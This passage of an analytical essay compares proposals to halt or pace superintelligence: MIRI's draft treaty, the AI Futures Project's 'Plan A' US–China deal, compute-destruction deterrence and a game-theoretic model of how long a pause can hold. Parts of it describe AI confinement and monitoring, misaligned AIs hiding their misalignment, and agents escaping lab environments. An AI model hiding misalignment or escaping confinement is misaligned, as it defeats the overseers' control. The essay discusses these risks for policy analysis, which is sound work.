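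These rules would seriously restrict scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues agree that limiting research is "normally a bad idea", but point out that governments have done it before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Whether this violates free speech remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

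They also reply that a successful superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power, which would threaten liberty far more than the treaty would. That is a good argument against an unregulated race, but it does not make the treaty's powers safe. A government could use a register of researchers to watch its critics. The Technical Body can also widen the definition of restricted research. Either founder can veto this, but researchers in other countries would have no such protection.

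### Countries outside the treaty and the use of force

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Countries that joined could own chips under supervision, which is the main incentive to sign. Non-members could still rent chips in monitored data centres, though members might stop this too.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain and has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Since even one outsider building superintelligence could be catastrophic, the draft treaty's Article I commits members to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders.

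Enforcement starts with diplomacy. Under Article XI, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand more monitoring, order the member to give up chips or call for sanctions. States can also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.

As a last resort, Article XII allows a "Protective Action", such as a cyberattack, the seizure of chips or a military strike on an AI facility. The attacking state has to act proportionately, announce its target and its conditions for stopping, and not seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. In an emergency, a state can skip the earlier steps. It also does not need permission from the Council, which reviews the action afterwards. A founder therefore cannot block an attack on its own data centre,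 though it can block an inspection.

This could start a war between nuclear powers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that states may attack anyway if they understand the danger, and that the treaty gives them alternatives, such as inspections and a process for settling disputes. Abecassis compares the agreement to defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

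The precedents in the draft are less reassuring. They include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, a cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges that came to light in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what China would do if the United States bombed one of its data centres. The threat of force is likely to deter small states much more reliably than it deters the treaty's founders.

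### Suspecting a covert project

Scher and colleagues identify threats to the treaty from countries that stay outside it and from covert state-backed projects in countries that have joined. Members can deny chips to outsiders, but a founding member already has them and can use its own intelligence agencies to hide a project. A leader who suspects such a project may have to weigh the risk that it succeeds against the risk of leaving the treaty and racing to build superintelligence first.

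Suppose an American president counts both a disaster and a Chinese superintelligence as a loss. The president thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a covert project and a 50% chance that such a project would succeed, so keeping the treaty carries a 10% chance of loss. If both countries race, the president expects a 50% chance of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 50% chance that China wins. The chance of loss from racing is therefore 75%. Even if China certainly has a covert project, the chance of loss under the treaty is only 50%, so the president should still keep it.

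If the president instead puts the risk of disaster at only 10% and the American chance of winning at 80%, racing carries a 28% chance of loss, and the president would abandon the treaty once a covert project seemed more than 56% likely. These figures are invented, but they show how the same intelligence report could lead one president to stay in the treaty and another to race. The treaty is therefore most stable when leaders agree that superintelligence is dangerous no matter who builds it.

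A president would also have options between doing nothing and racing, including publishing the evidence, imposing sanctions and sabotaging the suspected site. But if a covert project led to a fast takeoff, there might not be enough time for these to work.

### Building up to a treaty in stages

Appendix C of the draft describes a possible route to the treaty, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

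1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. They begin tracking chips and developing methods of verification.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information every year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them.
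4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentrations of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues think this follows the usual course of arms control, in which transparency and confidence-building come before strict limits. States often begin with what they can check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and a 1974 treaty capped them at 150 kilotons. Small steps also let governments act before they are willing to accept a full halt. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, uses such precedents to show that states have done similar things before, but warns against concluding that this treaty would be easy.

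The drawback is that a treaty can take years to negotiate. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiations. If the computation needed for a given AI ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time. MIRI imagined the draft treaty taking effect within one or two years.

### How the limits age

Even a prompt treaty would rest on what MIRI calls a "gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. The Technical Body could lower the limit as methods improved, but this would make inspections harder.

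Existing models may be a bigger problem. The draft lets people keep running them because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to do research that would advance superintelligence much. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments will also have to control what people use finished models for, which is more invasive. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision.

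A treaty signed in December 2026 would therefore need much stronger rules on the use of existing models. The research ban would make it illegal to use these models to develop better AI, but inspectors would find it very hard to check whether anyone was doing so.

### The cost of delay

A long halt could also lead to preventable deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

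His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

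That model compares launching now with never launching, so it leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. At current death rates, a person with a life expectancy of 40 years has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is 20%, waiting another year increases life expectancy only if safety research cuts the AI risk by about two percentage points. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best delay is no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

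Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study a finished AGI, so under many of his assumptions it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The treaty would halt development much earlier, and possibly for decades.

These results count only the interests of people alive today, as Bostrom acknowledges. If extinction also matters because it would prevent all future generations, even a small reduction in risk could justify a long delay. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that delay would leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that superintelligence might reduce, such as engineered pathogens. On this view, delay tends to help if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* objects more strongly to Bostrom's paper and calls speeding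 up AI in the present circumstances "abhorrent".

The late pause also requires a developer to stop at the right moment. It would have to hold back a finished AGI while rivals caught up, and the system might already be dangerous to study. In a fast takeoff, the months Bostrom would use for safety research might not exist. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because, they argue, nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If that is right, the deaths during a halt have to be weighed against a substantial chance of missing the last safe moment to pause.

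The treaty would make delay less harmful by allowing medical AI. Bostrom's reasoning supports this. He thinks that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because the risk of dying during that wait would be lower than the risk of dying in ten years at today's rates.

### Leaving the treaty and lifting the halt

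Under Article XV, a member can withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, it has to disable or hand over its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other states can still attack it later if it tries to build superintelligence. If one of the two founding superpowers left to race toward superintelligence, it would have good reason to keep its chips, and the other could take them only by force. Scher and colleagues suggest that the founders could instead install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips.

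The treaty has no end date, although members would review it every three years. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt:

- a strong alignment research field with a record of success over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

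The articles do not include these conditions or specify who would judge whether they have been met. In practice, the Council would decide when to end the halt, so either founder could prolong it indefinitely, and the two together could end it too soon.

The first condition may be particularly hard to meet. Researchers could study existing models but could not train much stronger ones. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach researchers much about alignment. If the same is true of today's models, decades of success with them would prove little. But training stronger models to get better evidence would bring back the danger the halt is meant to prevent.

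The halt would therefore lower the hazard without ending the risk period, since chips, trained models and expertise would remain. Scher and colleagues considered removing the chips and the factories that make them; a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity for a breakout. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI. The risk period would end only if researchers solved the control problem during the halt and the members then required every new project to use the solution.

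### Whether it already answers nationalisation

On paper, the treaty would survive nationalisation, because its limits bind the state and cover every laboratory in its jurisdiction, whoever owns it. It would also be harder to undo than a domestic rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes as the first working example of a compute threshold.

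Nationalisation could still make the treaty harder to enforce, because a state laboratory might qualify for the lighter inspections allowed at sensitive sites. A president could also withdraw the country from the treaty. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, even though that treaty, like this one, had no end date.

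## AI 2040: Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a deal that needs to last only about ten years. AI would keep improving under limits during that time, and would eventually help people solve the control problem. The group doubts that any treaty halting AI development for decades would survive the elections, crises and attempts to cheat over that period.

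The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026 as a year-by-year story, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. It is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The group assumes that the United States makes good choices, while China and everyone else act in their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. It then tries to predict what would follow. The group tested its plan this way because it thinks most AI policies prove unworkable once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed.

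AI 2040 recommends Plan A, and its supplement "Comparing Possible Plans" weighs it against four other American responses. In Plan B, the United States sabotages foreign projects to gain time. In Plan C, it uses its lead to work on safety. In Plan D, it simply races, and in Plan S, the world shuts down AI development. One of the writers, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

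### From the deal to the pause

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election. The president who takes office in 2029 cannot slow American companies down without giving China the lead, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China agrees because it also fears losing control of AI and, being behind, prefers an enforced tie to a likely defeat. According to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

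Both governments first declare their chips and stop all new training runs, while existing models keep serving customers. The "Verification Plan" supplement recommends that inspectors first check that chips are running only permitted models, and later check the content of training runs. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that checking training runs is arguably harder.

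Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, describes the rest of the system in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips. Auditors from both countries monitor the factories, which may sell only to licensed buyers. Existing chips move to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country can inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

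Training resumes in the early 2030s, after long negotiations. The same companies as before, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, train the models and sell access to them, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. The supplement "Capability Scaling Strategy" covers this stage. For safety, most of the improvement is supposed to come from more compute and little from better algorithms. A very large model can reason in text that people can read, while a smaller model with better algorithms might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can follow.

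Even with this slowdown, the scenario has the economy growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments have to cap growth at one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for compute. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, after adjustment for falling prices. Sympathetic readers doubt these forecasts most, but the plan would still work if growth were much lower.

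Around 2035, the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. AI at that point outperforms the best human experts but is not yet superintelligent. Plan A sets the limit there because today's safety methods might still more or less work on such systems, and because guards could contain them if the methods failed. On the scenario's default path, without a pause, only two months separate this level from superintelligence, so a government that slightly misjudged its models, or let one careless project run for a few months, could miss the stopping point.

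### What has to be true in 2040

During the pause, millions or billions of expert-level AIs work on alignment. People confine these AIs because they cannot assume the AIs are trustworthy. The data centres' network connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch the work and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Teams of people and AIs keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses. Researchers also build some deliberately misaligned models, under tight control, to learn whether they could escape.

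Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone, but that a few years might be enough if a billion honest AIs did research at a hundred times human speed. In the best case, these AIs would replace today's AI with more mathematical designs whose safety people can prove.

Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Elected leaders still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. From then on, the AIs also enforce the rules against dangerous projects. An even stricter test applies before anyone builds superintelligence. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after the handover in 2040, mainly for the sake of the story. Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long.

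The deal lowers the hazard for a decade but does not itself end the risk period. Something close to Dewey's sovereign AI then takes over. For this to be safe, the confinement has to hold for the whole pause, and the AIs' research has to be honest, or at least bad in ways that people can catch. A method for aligning superintelligence also has to exist, and people have to be able to tell that they have found it. This last condition may be the hardest. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI clever enough to understand its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to.

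Nate Soares of MIRI expects people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He suspects the honest answer would be to back off from anything like modern methods, and that governments would probably not listen. He still calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He doubts the plan would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down.

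If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. But the whole case for moving quickly is that such agreements do not last. If the deal looked likely to collapse within two years and researchers asked for five more years, governments would be under great pressure to declare alignment solved.

The group puts the chance that the world adopts Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he considers every alternative worse. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe.

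### Public research and dozens of companies

AI companies normally keep their research secret, and the plan would end this. Under the "Transparency Plan", companies would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, and outsiders would be able to see what their research data centres are doing. Conversations with customers would stay private.

Kokotajlo expects that publication would let safety researchers everywhere build on each other's work, rival governments see dangerous practices early, and the public learn exactly what values a company had put into its models. He also expects it to make racing less profitable, because a company could not keep a discovery to itself. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that countries could learn which work is frightening and stop doing it.

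The AI Futures Project makes an exception for the weights of frontier models. It advises against releasing them because a secret project could use them to start an intelligence explosion, and because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, which might let terrorists use it to design biological weapons.

If research is public and no company may rush ahead, others catch up. In the scenario, dozens of companies in several countries reach the frontier. "AI 2040: Plan A" favors this outcome and warns that otherwise one to three companies could take over most of the world's work and choose their AIs' values in secret. With many suppliers of similar models, customers and governments could switch away from one that behaved badly.

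Having many companies at the frontier does little harm while the deal holds, since none of them is allowed to race. If the deal fails, the small gaps between them become dangerous. In the 2013 race model, with all capabilities public and an enmity of 1, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the risk of disaster from 80% to 95%.

Openness creates a second danger. The Consortium, the plan's joint authority, decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, and its list of banned algorithms grows every year. A government that broke the deal could use all of them at once.

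### Mutually assured compute destruction

The plan also lets chips pile up during the slowdown. World compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson works out what this would mean if the deal broke down.

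| Year of breakdown | Compute compared with 2030 | An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 100 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | less than a day |

The plan aims to make the new chips unusable if the deal ends. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country can easily attack the other's. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If one side breaks the deal, the other withholds permission and seizes or destroys the violator's data centres, ideally without killing anyone. AI 2040: Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is related to a 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

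Davidson, who raised the problem with the group before publication, doubts that the threat would work. An intelligence explosion that lasts a day or two could be over before anyone noticed a violation. The cheating state could copy its models elsewhere, disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and send troops to defend the buildings. Deciding where to put data centres also gets complicated once more than two powers are at the frontier. If Europe put some within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them by itself.

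His main worry is that a state whose rival had cheated would not want to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears losing what it has if it strikes. The same fear would deter the state from destroying its rival's data centres, since it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the rival from quickly rebuilding. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

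Suppose a government counts disaster or defeat as a loss of 100 and the loss of its own data centres and factories as 30. Suppose also that a 20% chance of disaster or defeat remains if it carries out the threat. Its expected loss from doing so is 50 (30 plus 20% of 100), so it should act only if letting the breach pass would bring more than a 50% chance of disaster or defeat. A leader who thought AI fairly safe, or hoped to catch up, would let the breach pass, and a rival who knew this would have little reason to fear the threat.

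Davidson suggests keeping American forces away from the country that hosts American data centres. He also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb data centres, without waiting for a human. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of the world economy.

He leans towards freezing hardware at first and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but persuading them to destroy existing chips would be much harder. But better algorithms leak to secret projects and may produce AI whose reasoning nobody can read.

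Larsen's own argument in "Plan A Assumptions" strengthens Davidson's objection. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen thinks building the data centres is a good idea only if fast scaling brings large benefits and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. If Davidson is right about destruction, the plan should not include them.

### Covert projects

Because the two governments do not trust each other, the plan assumes that both will hide some chips. The "Covert AI Projects" supplement estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of them from company records and the size of the buildings. A project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, mainly because it would have so little compute.

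That decade depends heavily on how fast public algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two thirds a year, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips could do what all the world's chips could do at the start in less than four years. If it fell by half every two years, this would take about twelve years. The plan therefore depends on the Consortium holding algorithms back, or on most new algorithms being useful only at a very large scale.

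A sudden breakthrough that worked on few chips would also undermine the estimate. A commenter in the forum discussion *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that such breakthroughs have been rare and that the plan gives no reason to expect more. The group's figures suggest more certainty than its members have. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, many of them had different intuitions about covert projects, and their uncertainty remains substantial.

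The 98.5% figure may also be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. By comparison, 1.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips Epoch has counted worldwide is about 300,000. Not all smuggled chips would stay hidden under a deal, because large data centres are visible whatever they contain. By 2030 these chips would also be old and a much smaller share of the total.

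### How the deal could end

The supplement "Deal Decline" describes how the agreement might weaken and fail. One of Alexander's examples is the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years. Russia suspended the last one in 2023 over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026.

A shorter deal has fewer chances to fail. If each presidential election had a 20% chance of ending an agreement (an invented figure), a deal that began in 2029 would have a 64% chance of surviving the elections of 2032 and 2036. A fifty-year halt would have a 7% chance of surviving the twelve elections it would face. This is the strongest argument for Plan A over Plan S. The AI Futures Project says people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and that more capable AI would not help much with safety early on. It thinks even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse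 within about a decade.

If a government withdraws, the compute added under the deal is supposed to disappear. Each country keeps its pre-deal share of chips in storage, out of its rival's reach. In the scenario, the United States' share of compute would rise from 35% to 80%, while China's would fall from 20% to 8% and the rest of the world's from 45% to 12%. China would still have the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson therefore fears that Plan A could help China win a later race, though he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the chance of a Chinese win.

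The scenario leaves out the possibility that the American government takes over the country's AI companies. In a comment on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader, Tóth Csaba, raised this omission and doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The deal does not depend on private ownership, because its limits apply to chips and data centres. An American data centre in Mongolia would still be there after a change of owner. A government would also gain less by seizing a laboratory than it would today, because the research would already be public and foreign companies would offer similar models.

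The US government would still gain the companies' model weights and staff by taking them over. The plan has no single world regulator, and each country supervises its own companies, so after a takeover the American regulator would be supervising its own government. China's auditors would become the main check. The takeover would also end the competition within the United States that was meant to prevent a concentration of power.

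A new president is a more ordinary threat. Compute destruction works only while leaders on both sides remain convinced that a fast takeoff is unacceptable, and Davidson points out that a new government may not share that conviction. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions published a day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) wants other plans worked out in equal detail. The list also includes American domestic governance, where Larsen is open to changes ranging from easier hiring of technical staff to constitutional amendments.

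### Objections to the politics

Many critics think neither government would sign. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) collects their arguments. The software developer Kyle Corbitt cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada were chosen because it is a soft target. Yishan thinks China might accept equality in AI but never a deal that kept the United States ahead. The United States would still have nearly twice as much compute as China in 2040, a lead that China would reject by Yishan's reasoning and that Davidson considers too small.

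Mowshowitz, who does not endorse the plan as written, replies that peace treaties often look impossible until shortly before the parties sign. The months-long lockdowns of 2020 would have seemed just as unlikely in January of that year. These examples show that politics can change quickly in a crisis, but not that the change would produce this particular deal, whose parts depend on one another.

Ramez Naam, who also doubts that a runaway takeoff is possible, accepts that the plan's intentions are anti-authoritarian but says that its controls on computing violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this dispute depends on how capable AI will become. He says Naam's side is right if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but that leaving things alone is the more naive choice if superintelligence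 is likely by 2030. He suggests that both camps agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would trigger a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines.

Critics object to the length of the pause from both directions. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe. Larsen answers that under the plan, AI would advance quickly to the level of top experts and pause only then, which avoids the problem Amodei also sees in the early calls for a halt. Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts, wants a slower handover to AI than the one in the story. He also finds it hard to tell which events are goals and which are there for realism, and Larsen refers him to a supplement that separates them.

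### What the autumn of 2026 changed

"AI 2040: Plan A" predicted that the leading AI companies would strongly oppose the deal. But in September, several of those companies' leaders called for slower development. That makes a slowdown easier to imagine. However, Amodei wants to keep export controls and an American lead, and Plan A would give up much of that lead by publishing American research.

The plan's assumption that confinement will work looks weaker. The plan relies on keeping expert-level AIs inside their data centres for years, but in 2026 much less capable agents escaped twice from OpenAI's environments. Those environments had nothing like the physical barriers the plan proposes, so the escapes are more a warning about carelessness than a test of the plan.

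The verification tools are not yet ready to deploy. On 1 December, Lui warned against putting most of the technical and political effort into checking inference alone. The plan allows one or two years for work on verification, so its 2029 date is still possible if governments start soon.

In the meantime the group has turned to smaller proposals. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive them, and that is accurate enough to confirm a cut this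 large. But if the error applies to a company's whole stock of chips, it would be 60,000 chips for a company with a million, about twice what the forbidden run in the earlier example needed.

The plan's most doubtful assumption is its schedule. Kokotajlo's median date for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that it happens before the president who is supposed to propose the deal takes office. METR found in October that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, which is no reason to expect a later date.

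Kokotajlo has already changed the order of the plan, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China.

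## How long a pause between two rivals can hold

A pause like the one in Plan A lasts only while each country can respond in time if the other secretly resumes development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how long that might be. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a cheater needs less and less time to catch up, even if the gap between the two countries' AI stays the same. In Gan's main example, an agreement's drawbacks outweigh its benefits after 18.9 months.

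The model's inputs are illustrative, not estimates. Several come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered its figures for takeoff speed and risk "for the sake of example". The model is most useful for showing which conditions lengthen or shorten a pause.

### The model of a takeoff

Gan uses four equations, with time t in months, to model a leading country as it advances from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything.

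*Compute:* K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6). The country's compute K starts at K₀ and doubles every six months.

Capability F rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, at the rate dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK), where x is the share of compute K that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times the compute doubles the pace. Research productivity, φ(F), rises tenfold during the takeoff because better models help to build their successors. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and capability reaches its halfway point only after about 15.

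Safety knowledge S grows at the rate dS/dt = σ × y(s), where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research. At the usual share of 5%, S grows by σ = 0.086 a month. The multiplier y(s) rises with s, but with diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share makes S grow 1.5 times as fast.

The hazard is λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S). The first term, h(F), is the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much capability rises. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. A year of research at the usual share cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been.

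At full speed, the total hazard implies a 75% chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of that hazard falls in roughly the last three months.

### How the follower catches up

The second country starts six months behind. Its capability B grows in two ways:

dB/dt = own research + δ × (F − B)

In the model, the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows. The follower also gains from diffusion, which is progress that reaches it from the leader, for instance through published ideas, stolen algorithms or training on the leader's model outputs. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month, about 10.6% in Gan's calibration, and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured the 81% figure, which follows from the assumptions that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped.

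Catching up takes twice as long as the lead because the follower slows down as the gap shrinks. As a simplified example, suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower closes 3.4 units through its own research and 13.2% of the remaining gap through diffusion. It starts at 16.6 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it lasted. But its speed falls to 10 units a month when 50 units are left, and to little more than 3.4 near the end, so closing the whole gap takes 12 months.

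If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower's compute doubles every six months and its research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts after a year needs 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.74. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

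### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

The leader's response window is the time it has to detect and answer the follower's secret advance before being overtaken. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so the window equals the follower's catch-up time. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 more for sole control of advanced AI. If neither gains sole control, they split the 4 equally.

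| What a country does | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances secretly without an answer | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races against a racing rival | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while its rival gets away with advancing | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither country would pause without monitoring. If a country discovers its rival's secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 and staying paused only 0.6. The cheater then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying.

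If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month when somebody is cheating, the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Each country pays 27 × m for monitoring, and neither will pay more than 1.5, because an agreement is worth only that much more than a race.

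| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept that cost. Even before then, both could still end up racing, as in the assurance game.

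How long a pause can hold depends on the cost of monitoring and on how quickly a country can restart. If monitoring costs half as much, a 36-month pause can hold through month 31.8, when too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the planned restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If a country needs one month to restart, the pause can hold only through month 14.8, and if it needs two, only through month 10.9.

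The countries could also promise to do equal safety research and let each other check it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table makes cooperation worth 2.6 and keeps the agreement workable until month 25.5. If the deal fails, the follower goes back to its weaker safety programme, which gives it another reason to comply.

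### Rivals of similar strength

A follower with as much compute as the leader can do more of its own research and depends less on diffusion. If it is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, but at half that cost the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

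If the two countries also have equal capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately. An agreement then depends on how large a decisive lead has to be. If a country needs as much progress as the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff would bring to gain a lasting advantage, the pause can hold until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, the pause cannot start.

An agreement can also end sooner if one country expects to do better in a race than the other. If the leader would get 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. The last workable date moves forward to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if the leader would get 60%.

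Plan A would make the United States and China more alike by publishing AI research and narrowing the American lead. That may make China more willing to sign, but in Gan's model it would leave both sides less time to respond.

### When only one country slows down

A leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it spends that time on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe in either country falls from 80% to 29%. But other ways of slowing down can make the world less safe.

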